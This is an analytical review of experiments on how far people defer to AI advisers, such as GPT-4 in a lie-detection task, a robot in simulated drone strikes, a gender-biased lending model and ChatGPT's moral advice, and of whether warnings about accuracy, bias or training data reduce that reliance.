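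Engel and Grgić-Hlača's participants had jury experience, so they were more familiar with courts than most people, but jurors usually decide whether someone is guilty, not whether a defendant should wait for trial at home. Judges make bail decisions routinely and may already have firm views about risk-scoring tools. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite research in which judges varied greatly in how they used risk scores, and other research in which people in criminal justice found ways to limit algorithms' influence on their work. Some judges may therefore need no warning. Others may have seen the same warning in so many reports that they no longer read it.

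*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* found that judges' decisions, unlike laypeople's predictions, depended partly on factors unrelated to the likelihood of re-arrest. A change in a judge's estimate of risk may therefore affect her decision even less than the threshold example suggests.

There is evidence that algorithms influence real judges in close cases. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, where a small influence can change a judge's decision, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50%.

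Albright's results fit the idea that recommendations protect judges' reputations. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the algorithm can point to its advice. She might therefore follow a recommendation even if she doubts the data behind it. A warning could weaken this protection, because critics could ask why she relied on a tool that nobody had validated in her state. Experiments with laypeople can't measure either effect, since participants have no reputation to lose if a defendant they release commits another crime.

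## Do people discount AI advice when told the system is biased or often wrong?

People discount AI advice somewhat if the warning is specific. People told that an AI adviser was right only one time in five switched to its answers about a third less often, and people told that a lending model favoured men approved somewhat more women. But people told only that a robot could be wrong still deferred to it in most disagreements.

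These warnings all describe the system's output, so people don't have to infer from the training data that the advice may be bad. If people ignored these warnings too, their indifference to training data would seem to be part of a general disregard for warnings about AI.

### An adviser that is right one time in five

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television game show from the 1950s. Three contestants claim to be the same person, for example an army captain who climbs mountains. The real person must answer questions truthfully, but the other two may lie. Participants read a sworn statement by the real person and the contestants' answers, then guessed who was genuine. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

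The researchers also had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, guess who was genuine in 132 transcripts, and it guessed correctly in 56% of them. They then drew three sets of five transcripts from the 132. GPT-4 had been right about one transcript in the first set, two in the second and three in the third, so the same model could serve as a weak, medium or strong adviser.

Each of the 545 US participants read one set of five transcripts and made a guess about each. They then saw the AI's guesses and chose, for each transcript, whether to submit the AI's guess or their own. Participants earned $3 if the guess they submitted for one randomly chosen transcript was correct. Half of them knew only that an AI had also made guesses, while the other half read how many it had got right, for instance one of the five, "which is equal to a 20% accuracy rate".

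| Adviser | Answers switched, accuracy not disclosed | Answers switched, accuracy disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (20% right) | 21.5% | 13.6% |
| Medium (40% right) | 24.3% | 17.1% |
| Strong (60% right) | 24.9% | 22.9% |

These figures are shares of all answers, so they are lower than the usual switch rate, which counts only cases where the participant first disagreed with the AI. If participants first agreed with the AI a third of the time, for example, the switch rates for the weak adviser would be about 32% and 20%.

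Participants who didn't know the AI's accuracy followed all three advisers about equally. Telling participants the accuracy reduced switching by 37% for the weak adviser and 30% for the medium one, both statistically significant drops. It made no significant difference for the strong adviser.

Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute this to people's expectations. At the end of the experiment, the uninformed participants estimated that the AI had been right about nearly 60% of the transcripts, whichever adviser they had. The strong adviser's actual accuracy of 60% was therefore close to what people expected, while an accuracy of 20% was much lower than they expected.

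The size of the drop fits this explanation fairly well. Uninformed participants who credited the AI with one more correct guess were about 4.35 percentage points more likely to switch. On average, people with the weak adviser thought it had got 2.7 guesses right, when it had got 1. Correcting that mistake should lower switching by 1.7 × 4.35 = 7.4 points, and the actual drop was 7.9. For the medium adviser, the same calculation predicts a drop of 3.6 points, only half the actual drop. So people seem to have used the disclosed figure at least as much as their own guess about the AI's quality.

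Disclosure may have mattered more for the weak adviser than for the strong one, but this is less certain. In a regression that controlled for participants' confidence and how difficult they found each transcript, disclosure lowered switching by 8.7 points for the weak adviser and 1.8 for the strong one. The difference between those drops could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

### Less switching, but no more correct answers

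The researchers write that participants' performance recovered once they knew how weak the adviser was. That is true only in a limited sense.

| Adviser | Accuracy disclosed? | Correct before seeing the AI's guesses | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | No | 30.1% | 25.5% |
| Weak | Yes | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| Medium | No | 39.8% | 37.5% |
| Medium | Yes | 41.8% | 44.0% |
| Strong | No | 37.4% | 47.9% |
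| Strong | Yes | 36.2% | 46.2% |

With the weak adviser, uninformed participants lost 4.6 percentage points by switching answers, while informed participants lost only 0.4. (The article calls the 0.4-point change a gain, but its own percentages show a loss.) Both groups still ended up with about 25% correct, because the informed group had started 4.6 points lower, before anyone in it had heard of the AI. That initial gap can only be chance, and it makes the disclosure look more protective than it may have been, since people with fewer correct answers have fewer to lose.

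The accuracy comparisons also treat each participant's five answers as if they came from five different people, which can make a chance difference look too convincing. The finding on switching doesn't have this problem, because the regression accounts for several answers coming from the same person.

Informed participants with the weak adviser still switched 0.7 times each on average, compared with 1.1 times for the uninformed. They didn't necessarily ignore the accuracy figure, since someone who knows that the AI is right about exactly one transcript in five might sensibly switch once, where its guess looks most convincing. But participants couldn't tell which guess was right, so switching didn't help them.

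With the strong adviser, people made the opposite mistake. They knew that the AI was right on 60% of the transcripts. Their own first guesses were right on 36%. They would have scored 60% by submitting all of the AI's guesses, but they scored 46%. When asked, participants in this group estimated that their own guesses were about 60% likely to be correct on average, which would make them about as accurate as the AI.

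People therefore need to know their own accuracy to make good use of an adviser's accuracy figure. The medium adviser was right 40% of the time and the participants 42%, so the figure gave them little reason to prefer their own guesses. They still switched less, presumably because they thought they were right 61% of the time.

### A robot that said it could be wrong

Holbrook and colleagues gave participants in their simulated drone strikes a warning without a figure. In the first of two experiments, 135 people played twelve rounds. In each round, they saw eight images for about two thirds of a second each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

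A humanoid robot then agreed or disagreed with the participant's answer. It had described itself as programmed to process images but fallible, and had stressed that the decisions were up to the participant. In reality, it disagreed at random in half of the rounds. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their decision about the missile went against their first identification 61.9% of the time. When it agreed, they changed their answer only 1.2% of the time, so second thoughts alone don't explain the reversals. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but in rounds where the robot disagreed, their final answers were right only 53.8% of the time.

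If participants' first answers were as accurate in those rounds as in the others, the published percentages imply that they abandoned about 72% of their wrong answers and 53% of their correct ones. People who kept their answers had started out more confident (66 out of 100) than people who deferred to the robot (49). Those who deferred were no more confident afterwards (about 48). They seem to have deferred because they were unsure, without becoming convinced that the robot was right.

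Holbrook and colleagues also compared a life-sized robot in the room with one projected onto a screen, and participants followed both equally. In the second experiment they varied how humanlike a virtual robot was. People trusted the most humanlike version modestly more than the least humanlike, and again reversed most of their decisions when the robot disagreed.

None of these comparisons measures the warning's effect, because everyone in the first experiment heard the robot call itself fallible. We don't know whether people would have followed it more or less without that remark. The researchers cite an earlier experiment in which people trusted a robot more if it made a mistake and reacted with humanlike emotion than if it made no mistake and stayed neutral. Admitting fallibility could likewise make a machine seem intelligent, and participants who thought this robot was intelligent were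 more likely to give way to it.

The warning also contained very little information, because even a very good robot is fallible. Participants who were right 72% of the time would have done well to follow a robot that was right 95% of the time. The researchers call the result overtrust, which is fair given that the robot's advice was worthless, but the participants didn't know it was worthless.

Could they have worked it out from how often it disagreed? Someone who is right 72% of the time should disagree with a robot that is right 90% of the time in about a third of rounds, assuming that their mistakes are unrelated:

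0.72 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.90 = 0.32

That is about four rounds out of twelve. Six disagreements would hint that something was wrong with the robot, but only to participants who knew that most of their own answers were right. People who think they are guessing expect to disagree with even a perfect robot half of the time. Participants' average confidence was only 55 out of 100, so many of them probably saw nothing odd. They underestimated themselves and had no accuracy figure for the robot, unlike the readers of game-show transcripts, who overestimated themselves but had a figure for the AI.

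### A lending model that favoured men

A system can also be unfair to some people while being reasonably accurate overall. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) tested a warning about such unfairness on 350 US participants. The participants predicted whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. For each applicant, they saw six facts, such as loan size and occupation, and a model's prediction.

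The loan records were real, but the researchers added a gender to each borrower. They assigned genders so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time, and a model trained on these records learned to rate women lower. In one version of the study, the six facts about each applicant included gender. In the other, participants and the model saw the applicant's university instead, and the model rated people from women's colleges lower. The university was a proxy, a feature that can stand in for gender because the two are correlated.

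Participants judged ten applicants, answered some questions, read a disclosure and then judged ten more. In each batch of ten, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time.

Everyone read the bias disclosure. It explained a rule that a disadvantaged group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the advantaged group's. It then reported that the model had accepted 60% of the men and 40% of the women in the first batch, which put the women's rate at about 67% of the men's.

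Some participants who saw universities also read a correlation disclosure, which showed how strongly each college was associated with women or men in the model's training data. The others read only that models can discriminate through proxies, such as postcodes for race. The correlation disclosure describes the training data, but participants read it together with a plain statement of what was wrong with the output.

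More than half of the participants also saw an explanation of each prediction, a bar chart showing how far each fact had moved the prediction towards "complete" or "late". The table shows, in percentage points, how explanations and disclosures changed the share of women whom participants accepted. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| What was added | Gender shown | University shown |
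|---|---|---|
| Explanations, before any disclosure | −13* | −7* |
| Bias disclosure, no explanations | +6 | +3 |
| Bias and correlation disclosures, no explanations | n/a | +8 |
| Bias disclosure, with explanations | +8* | +7* |
| Bias and correlation disclosures, with explanations | n/a | +10* |

None of these significantly changed the share of men accepted. With five applicants, a rise of 10 percentage points means roughly one more woman accepted for every two participants. A participant who otherwise copied the model could have equalized the acceptance rates for men and women by accepting one more woman.

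### Noticing the bias and going along with it

Explanations made decisions less fair even when they helped people notice the bias. Participants who could see a bar for gender agreed much less that the AI was fair to both genders (by 0.89 on a five-point scale), but then relied on it more, accepting fewer women than participants who had no bar chart.

When the chart showed universities, participants didn't notice the bias any more than they did without the chart, and some adopted the model's assessment of the colleges. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Participants without explanations tended to rely on their own idea of which universities were prestigious.

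Among people who saw no explanations, the bias disclosure didn't significantly change opinions or decisions. Adding the correlation disclosure made them rate the model as less fair, but their decisions didn't become significantly fairer. Among those who saw universities and explanations, the two disclosures together made people rate the model as less fair and brought the women's acceptance rate closer to the men's. The ratio between the two rates rose by 0.16, compared with 0.10 after the bias disclosure alone. Each figure has a standard error of 0.035, so the extra benefit of the correlation disclosure could easily be chance.

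Goyal and colleagues may go too far in concluding that neither explanations nor disclosures are enough by themselves. Without explanations, the two disclosures raised women's acceptance by 8 points, which wasn't statistically significant. With explanations, the bias disclosure raised it by a similar 7 points, which was significant. But the groups without explanations had only about 50 people each, compared with nearly 70 in the groups with explanations, so an effect of that size was harder to detect in them. Disclosure may help about equally with or without explanations.

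The explanations may also have caused much of the problem that the disclosures then fixed, since people given both explanations and disclosures made no fairer decisions than people given neither.

It is hard to tell exactly how much the disclosures changed participants' decisions, because no group judged the second batch of applicants without a warning. By then, participants had some practice and had answered questions about whether the AI was fair to both genders. Either could have led them to treat women differently. Comparing participants who did and didn't read the correlation disclosure avoids this problem, but that comparison has the least certain result.

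Accepting more women lowered accuracy by about 2 points among participants who saw universities and explanations. This doesn't show they were wrong to discount the model, because the researchers had built the data so that women repaid late more often, then scored predictions against that data. Correcting the bias was almost certain to lower measured accuracy. US law bars lenders from considering gender even where it predicts repayment.

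### People who deferred after reading about the bias

Some participants kept following the model because they trusted its judgment, not because they had missed the disclosure. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Another thought an AI usually does better than a professional, "let alone an amateur like me".

The first of these participants was right that men in the data repaid on time more often. But the disclosure had described this pattern as discrimination to avoid, and the participant took it as a sign that the model had useful information. Someone who reasons this way will not respond to a warning that a system is biased, even if they understand it well. The comment about amateurs, by contrast, concerns accuracy, which the disclosure hadn't mentioned. A participant with no experience of lending might well be less accurate than the model.

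Other participants wanted to correct the bias but didn't know how. One suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but wasn't sure how to tell from the charts whether the model had discriminated. Some who had read the correlation disclosure couldn't remember which colleges were for women. Many recognised the bias but gave a neutral answer, which the researchers counted as agreeing with the model. One changed a women's college applicant from "complete" to "late" because the bar chart appeared to have more negatives than positives, although the positives would have outweighed the negatives without the college's bar.

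Goyal and colleagues give these remarks as examples and don't say how common they were. A more systematic result suggests that the disclosures did affect people inclined to defer to AI. Before the disclosures, participants who trusted AI in general made less fair decisions than others. Afterwards, trust in AI was no longer significantly linked to how fair their decisions were.

### Figures, direction and right answers

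The three studies differ in what they disclosed and in how well they could detect a response.

| | Bhattacharya and colleagues | Holbrook and colleagues, first experiment | Goyal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The AI got 1, 2 or 3 of 5 right | The robot can be wrong | The model accepts 60% of men and 40% of women |
| Figure to compare with one's own accuracy | Yes | No | No |
| Shows which advice to doubt | No | No | Yes, predictions that women will repay late |
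| Correct answer | A fact | A fact | A repayment record built to contain the bias |
| Comparison without the warning | A separate group | None | The same people's earlier decisions |
| Response | Less switching to weak and medium advisers | Unknown | More women accepted, mainly where explanations were shown |

An accuracy figure tells people how far to trust an AI adviser overall, but they still have to guess which answers are wrong. That is why participants with the weak AI switched less but didn't finish with more correct answers than the uninformed. Disclosing the direction of bias narrowed down the suspect predictions much further, and participants accepted more women without significantly changing how many men they accepted. They still couldn't tell from the disclosure which women the model had misjudged, so anyone who wanted to overrule it had to choose among them.

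A warning that an AI system "can be wrong" doesn't specify what kind of mistake to expect, and people may doubt one ability of a machine while accepting another. For example, a participant in *Robots in the moral loop* called the robot "useful for intel" but didn't particularly trust its advice.

An accuracy figure probably helps most when it contradicts what people assumed. Uninformed participants in the lie-detection study thought the AI was right more than half of the time, well above the actual figure of 20%. That figure is also worse than guessing, so people can interpret it even if they don't know how accurate they are themselves. By contrast, adding a statement that accuracy was low to the warnings attached to COMPAS, a risk tool, did not change bail decisions. But bail differs from a game show in too many other ways to conclude that the missing figure was the reason.

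Whether a task has a correct answer matters less here than one might expect. The game show and the drone task both had correct answers, but participants in the drone task never found out whether they were right, and those in the lie-detection study found out only at the end, so neither group could learn from feedback during the task. However, researchers can't give an accuracy figure for an adviser on whether to hire a friend, because that question has no correct answer. They could still tell participants how often the adviser sides with friends, much as the loan disclosure reported how often the model accepted men and women.

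The two studies don't establish that people respond to figures and ignore vague admissions, even though participants resisted the weak AI and followed the robot. In the lie-detection study, the researchers gave the warning just before people chose, the adviser was a line of text, and participants had a written transcript to reason about. In the drone study, the robot gave the warning when it introduced itself, it spoke and gestured, and participants had only a fading memory of an image. Any of these differences could explain why people followed the robot so readily. The rates also aren't directly comparable, since 13.6% is a share of all answers and 58.3% is a share of disagreements. A cleaner test would tell a random half of the drone operators that the robot is right only half of the time and leave everything else the same.

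The lending study is just as hard to compare with the other two. Its warning was about fairness, so a participant could fully believe it and still think the model predicted repayment well. The study also measured success by how equally people treated men and women, while the others counted correct answers.

The best-controlled result is therefore the 37% drop in switching after people learned that an adviser was right one time in five. That is a modest response to a very blunt warning. The experiments on criminals' data could have missed a discount about that large, according to the interval calculated earlier from their standard errors. So people may respond somewhat to both kinds of warning. The apparent contrast may arise partly because a response was easier to detect in the lie-detection study, where each participant made five decisions and a randomly chosen group did not see the disclosure.

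## Why might people disregard what they know about the data?

People may notice a flaw in the training data but not apply that knowledge to the advice in front of them. This explanation best fits the evidence, but no experiment has tested it directly, and there are at least five others. Any explanation has to account for two results from the 2022 study by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl. Participants followed advice from an algorithm modelled on convicted criminals (an effect of 17.5 points) but ignored advice from a convicted criminal (1.6 points). Many things could make people open to advice in general, but few would explain why they followed the algorithm and not the convict.

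### A way out of a hard choice

People torn between a friend and a duty may welcome advice because it settles the matter for them. If they want the dilemma resolved more than they want to be convinced, advice without reasons should influence them as much as advice with reasons.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,269 participants, first described in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* and published in 2026 as *Justification optional*. Participants read a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others, followed by advice that came with or without a brief justification. The team attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or a human moral adviser. Adding reasons didn't make participants more willing to accept the advice from either source. The team suggests that advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma, and that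 chatbots worsen an old problem by making advice on almost anything easy to get.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found something similar with less dramatic dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. In their third study, 663 UK participants judged a dilemma of this kind, tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI (really OpenAI's GPT-4o), and then judged the dilemma again after AdviceAI had recommended the selfish option. Some participants read sensible reasons for the recommendation, some read absurd ones, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated, and others read only a neutral summary of the dilemma.

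The recommendation without reasons moved judgments 6.9 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale. The one with sensible reasons moved them about 10 points, inferred from the 8.4-point average across the two groups, which were nearly the same size. The 3-point difference isn't statistically significant, but the published test results imply a 95% interval of roughly −1 to 7 points, so the recommendation with sensible reasons could have had up to twice the influence of the one without reasons.

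Absurd reasons moved people 6.9 points away from the recommendation. People who only wanted someone to decide for them could have ignored the nonsense and followed the recommendation, so participants evidently read the advice closely enough to notice obvious faults. Landes and colleagues think people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it if it does. They hadn't predicted that absurd reasons would have the opposite effect, and they advise caution about that result.

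Deciding what to charge an uncle for a laptop isn't very distressing either, so relief from distress can't be the only reason people take moral advice. They may simply want to save effort. Wolff favours this explanation, arguing that people use moral advice as a shortcut whether it comes from an AI or a human.

The convict's advice offered the same way out and was just as easy to follow. Perhaps people need advice they could mention without embarrassment, and a criminal's approval is a poor excuse for hiring a friend. But approval from a program trained on data from criminals isn't much better. For the algorithm to provide an excuse where the convict didn't, participants must have thought that the criminals in its training data hardly affected its advice, and that belief is what needs explaining. The wish for a way out may make people receptive to advice, but something else must explain why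 they disregard the data.

### Anchoring on useless advice

Advice may also act as an anchor, as the altered COMPAS scores did. In that case, just having it in mind would influence people, even if they knew it was worthless.

Schultze (2010), in *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge*, found that participants relied heavily on supposedly competent advisers but couldn't completely discount useless ones. Earlier research had mostly shown that people give advice too little weight. In four later experiments, people moved their estimates towards advice that the researchers had introduced as useless. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for any deliberate use of the advice.

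The convict's advice should have anchored people too, but it moved them by only 1.6 points, or about 9 at the top of the margin of error. If anchoring works equally well for both advisers, it probably accounts for about a tenth of the 17.5 points by which the algorithm's advice moved people, and at most half.

Anchoring also explains moral verdicts less well than numerical estimates. Someone who hears "163 pounds" can start from that number and adjust it, but "acceptable" doesn't match a particular point on a slider. In the study by Landes and colleagues, people who read absurd reasons for a recommendation moved away from it, even though they had the same recommendation in mind as everyone else.

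Anchoring also doesn't predict that a bad adviser will be as influential as a good one. Schultze's participants discounted incompetent advisers, though not completely. Anchoring could therefore explain why advice still has some influence after people are told about the data, but not why the 2022 study shows no sign that they discounted it.

### A machine with nothing to gain

A convict might lie or enjoy misleading a recruiter, but an algorithm has no such motives. People may also believe that a machine handles data objectively, whatever the data are. Researchers call the tendency to trust a machine more than a human the "machine heuristic".

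Either belief would explain why participants treated the convict and the algorithm so differently, but distrust of the convict's motives would have to be extreme. Suppose a participant thinks that convicts judge such dilemmas correctly 70% of the time, and that this convict says what he really thinks with probability h and otherwise answers at random. (These numbers are invented.) She starts out thinking it equally likely that hiring the friend is acceptable or unacceptable. If the algorithm faithfully reproduces convicts' judgments, its approval raises her estimate from 50% to 70%. The convict's approval raises it by less:

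convict's effect = 20 × h percentage points

The convict's influence in 2022 was 1.6 / 17.5, or 9%, of the algorithm's. If participants' scores moved in proportion to their beliefs, they must have thought that the convict gave his honest opinion 9% of the time (h = 0.09). At the top of the margin of error, h would be about a half, which is more plausible.

There is some evidence that people see machines as having no character to distrust. In *Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022), 428 participants acted as drone operators in a computer simulation. Some chose where to deliver gas masks after a chemical accident, and others chose where to shoot down a terrorist's drone. They knew how many people were at each location and how likely those people were to be saved or killed. They made four decisions with advice from a human expert and four with equally good advice from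 an AI.

| | AI | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the adviser's ability (out of 7) | 5.66 | 5.15 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals (out of 7) | 4.46 | 5.00 |
| Participants who said a moral quality didn't fit the adviser, average per quality | 28% | 10% |

The last row covers qualities such as sincerity and integrity. More than a quarter of participants, on average, thought such words didn't apply to the AI, so calling it dishonest would make little sense to them. Hearing that an AI imitates criminals might not change that. But participants who did rate the AI's morals rated them lower than the human's, so seeing AI as outside morality didn't mean thinking it impartial.

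Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that participants may have considered the AI more objective and less ideological, but they didn't measure this. The drone task also involved comparing probabilities and numbers of people, which computers are good at, whereas deciding whether to hire a friend doesn't involve that kind of calculation.

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people don't see machines as morally neutral. They expect an artificial adviser to be utilitarian, judging actions by whether they produce the best overall outcome, and they distrust advisers who reason that way. Wolff's third study is also hard to reconcile with a general preference for machines. Participants received advice from an AI and a human at the same time. When the two disagreed, participants didn't generally favor either one, and their choices depended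 on what the advice was and how helpful they found it.

Believing that a machine is objective isn't a good reason to ignore its training data. An algorithm that imitates criminals perfectly, without adding any bias of its own, will give the advice that criminals would give. To justify ignoring the data, participants would have to believe that the algorithm corrected the criminals' judgments, and nothing in the vignette suggested that it did.

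### A flaw that people leave with the data

People may accept that the data are bad and still not conclude that the advice may be bad. They learn about the data as a fact about where the system came from, and when they are busy deciding what to do, they may not connect that fact to the advice.

Long before anyone tested AI advisers, psychologists found that people can disregard what they know about a sample. In *Insensitivity to Sample Bias* (1980), Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett showed participants an interview with a prison guard who came across as either humane or inhumane. Some participants learned he was typical of guards, and others that he was highly atypical. The interview shaped people's opinions of prison guards in general even when they knew this one was atypical. An account of a single welfare recipient similarly affected attitudes to welfare recipients.

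In both cases people have the information they need and don't use it, but the parallel is loose. Those participants drew their own conclusions from a biased sample, whereas people with an AI adviser have to judge the AI's conclusions. A filmed interview is also much more vivid than a remark that someone is atypical, while the 2022 vignette described the algorithm and gave its verdict in equally plain sentences.

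The second study by Landes and colleagues offers closer evidence. Its 490 participants judged a dilemma, then asked AdviceAI about two problems of their own choosing. The researchers had told the chatbot to give half of the participants useful answers and the rest advice that only looked useful. One participant who asked about lazy teammates on a group project was told to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants then saw AdviceAI recommend either the altruistic or the selfish option in the original dilemma, and judged the dilemma again. This final advice was sensible and didn't depend on whether AdviceAI's earlier answers had been useful.

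| AdviceAI's earlier answers | Participants' rating of its advice (−50 to 50) | Effect of the final advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 38 | 23.8 points |
| Useless | −33 | 29.1 points |

Participants clearly noticed that the second AdviceAI was terrible, but its final advice had a slightly larger effect than the good version's. The effects, calculated from the study's regression, compare how far the altruistic and selfish advice moved people's judgments. The difference between the versions is 5.3 points, with an interval from 4.6 points smaller to 15.2 points larger, so any discount was probably less than 4.6 / 23.8, or about a fifth. The studies on criminals' data could have missed a discount of more than a third. The researchers also assigned participants to the good and bad versions at random, which the 2022 team did not do.

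Following AdviceAI was more defensible than it looks, however, because participants could read the final advice and see that this time it made sense, which is a good reason to follow even a bad adviser. Their rating of the useless version rose from −33 to about 1 afterwards. In the third study, people followed a recommendation given without reasons, but there AdviceAI had always given useful answers. Landes and colleagues never combined a useless adviser with a bare recommendation, which would be much closer to the 2022 vignette, where participants had only a verdict and a description of its source.

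Several results discussed earlier fit this explanation. People reacted to bad systems when they had help making the connection. They had an accuracy figure in the lie-detection study and a tutorial on data quality when choosing among AI systems. In the emotion-recognition study, they had to rate the system's training data just before rating the system itself. Participants in the experiment with the talking agent Floka had no such help and didn't react.

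This explanation easily accounts for the convict, because the flaw is in the speaker himself. It doesn't depend on special beliefs about machines, so if it's right, people should be just as careless with a human who passes on criminals' judgments. Its main weakness is that nobody has shown that participants in the 2022 study remembered the criminals and thought them a bad source. People who missed the description, or who didn't object to the source, would have behaved the same way.

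### Influence that people don't notice

A recruiter who believes she made up her own mind has no reason to go back and discount the advice. She may remember that the algorithm learned from criminals but consider that fact irrelevant to her decision.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, looked for this kind of unawareness three weeks after OpenAI released the chatbot. They had asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five, and some of its answers supported the sacrifice while others opposed it. Participants read one of these answers, attributed either to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser. They then judged either the standard trolley problem or a version in which the only way to stop the trolley was to push a large stranger off a bridge.

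The advice changed judgments in both versions, whether or not participants knew that it came from ChatGPT. In the bridge version, it reversed the majority view. ChatGPT had somewhat less influence than the moral adviser in that version, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054). In the other version, the two were about equally influential.

Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, but only 67% said the same of the other participants. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* reports that 80% denied any influence. That is a slightly different claim, since advice can make people more confident in a judgment they would have made anyway.

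The percentage alone doesn't prove that people underestimate their susceptibility, because advice can have a sizeable average effect without changing most people's decisions. The same applies to the similar answers in the 2022 study.

Krügel and colleagues have better evidence. They used participants' answers to work out how each group would have judged without advice. Random assignment should have made the groups alike, so these hypothetical judgments should have been about the same in every group. Some invented numbers show the logic:

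| | Read advice for the sacrifice | Read advice against it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved of the sacrifice | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 30 |
| Said the advice had changed their judgment | 10 | 10 | |
| Would have approved without advice, by their own account | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 10 |

In this example, participants have accounted for 20 of the 30 points and do not know about the other 10. In the real experiment, a statistically significant difference remained in both versions and for both advisers. The team concludes that participants had adopted ChatGPT's random position as their own.

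Landes and colleagues found much the same in their third study. Participants were equally likely to say they would have given their answer regardless of the advice, although a recommendation without reasons had shifted their answers towards the selfish option and one with absurd reasons had shifted them away from it. People who read sensible reasons also reported more rethinking than people who read none, but their judgments did not change significantly more.

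So there is fairly good evidence that people misjudge how much advice affects them. But advice can influence people even when they notice its effect. In Wolff's fourth study, participants made a decision, received advice and then decided again. They were much less likely to stick with their first decision when the advice opposed it. People who switch so soon after choosing almost certainly notice that they changed their minds.

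Unawareness also doesn't explain why the convict had so little influence, since his advice could have affected people without their noticing, just as the algorithm's did. More likely, unawareness keeps people from correcting an influence that has some other cause.

The 2023 experiment also makes inattention seem more likely. The team recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 (41%) who correctly identified both their adviser and what it had recommended. Many participants in the 2022 study may also have forgotten about the criminals, but inattention alone would explain the result only if nearly nine in ten had forgotten, which is unlikely.

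### Reasons to follow a flawed adviser

Following advice based on bad data may also be reasonable. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins compares anchoring to pricing a four-bedroom house by starting from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door. That price is wrong for the larger house but still informative, and a sensible buyer adjusts it for the extra bedroom. A participant who can't decide between a friend and a stranger might likewise give some weight to an algorithm that learned from criminals.

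A participant could have a good reason to prefer the algorithm to a single convict, because the algorithm draws on many convicts' judgments. Suppose each convict judges a dilemma correctly 60% of the time, and that they make their mistakes independently. The majority verdict of 25 convicts would then be right about 85% of the time. If the participant starts out 50% confident that an option is right, one convict's approval should raise her confidence to 60%, while the majority's approval should raise it to about 85%. She would then be justified in giving the algorithm's advice more weight than the convict's, even though both come from the same source.

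The calculation depends on the convicts' mistakes being independent. If most convicts are too lenient about favouring friends, asking 25 of them just gives a lenient answer more consistently. People who worry about training data from criminals are presumably worried about a shared bias like this.

A reasonable participant would also put more trust in an algorithm with better data. If impartial advisers are right 70% of the time, a majority of 25 is right about 98% of the time, so its approval is worth 48 points, compared with 35 for the criminals' algorithm. She should therefore discount the criminals' algorithm by a little over a quarter. The 2022 study could easily have missed a discount of that size, so its participants may have taken the data into account more than the results suggest.

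People who follow a bad adviser aren't always making reasonable use of weak evidence. In the lie-detection study, some participants switched to the answers of an AI they knew was less accurate than random guessing, which is much harder to defend.

### Distrusting AI and following it

People often say they trust AI less than humans on moral questions, which may seem surprising if they follow its advice because they think it is worth something. *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds* (Shryock, 2025) reports that, in research by Myers and Everett, participants preferred human advisers to AI even when both gave identical advice. Participants who agreed with the AI's advice still expected to disagree with it in future.

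Someone can accept a particular recommendation because it seems right and still doubt that the adviser will be right next time. Jim Everett told the University of Kent that trust in AI also depends on whether people are comfortable with the kind of moral reasoning it uses. A questionnaire about AI advisers in general picks up this discomfort, but the discomfort may have little effect on whether a person takes one piece of advice about an uncle's laptop.

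In the first study by Landes and colleagues, 189 participants read advice on six everyday dilemmas, supposedly from ChatGPT or from a human with a doctorate in philosophy. They rated the human as more reliable (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100), but the two advisers influenced them about equally. The researchers take this as a sign that an adviser people trust more is not always more persuasive.

The study is too small to show it, though. The AI's reliability rating was 11% lower than the human's. If its influence had also been 11% lower, the effect of its advice would have been about 1.5 points smaller than the human's, which is too small to detect with a margin of error of about ±11 points. The second study is much more convincing because people's opinions of the two versions of AdviceAI differed greatly, yet the worse one had no less influence.

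Tolmeijer and colleagues also report that people had less moral trust in the AI than in the human but relied on it more. It is safer to conclude that people relied on both about equally, because on average over the four decisions they overruled the AI 46% of the time and the human 47%. They overruled the AI less often than the human in the third and fourth decisions (39% against 46%, then 38% against 43%) and slightly more often in the first two (52% against 50%, then 55% against 49%), though the differences in the first two weren't significant.

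These rates also don't show how much influence either adviser had. Each decision had three options, so some participants would have chosen the recommended one anyway, and nobody decided without advice for comparison. The researchers hadn't given anyone a reason to doubt the AI. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that participants may have trusted its ability enough to make up for their doubts about its morals, but a warning about its training data could have changed that.

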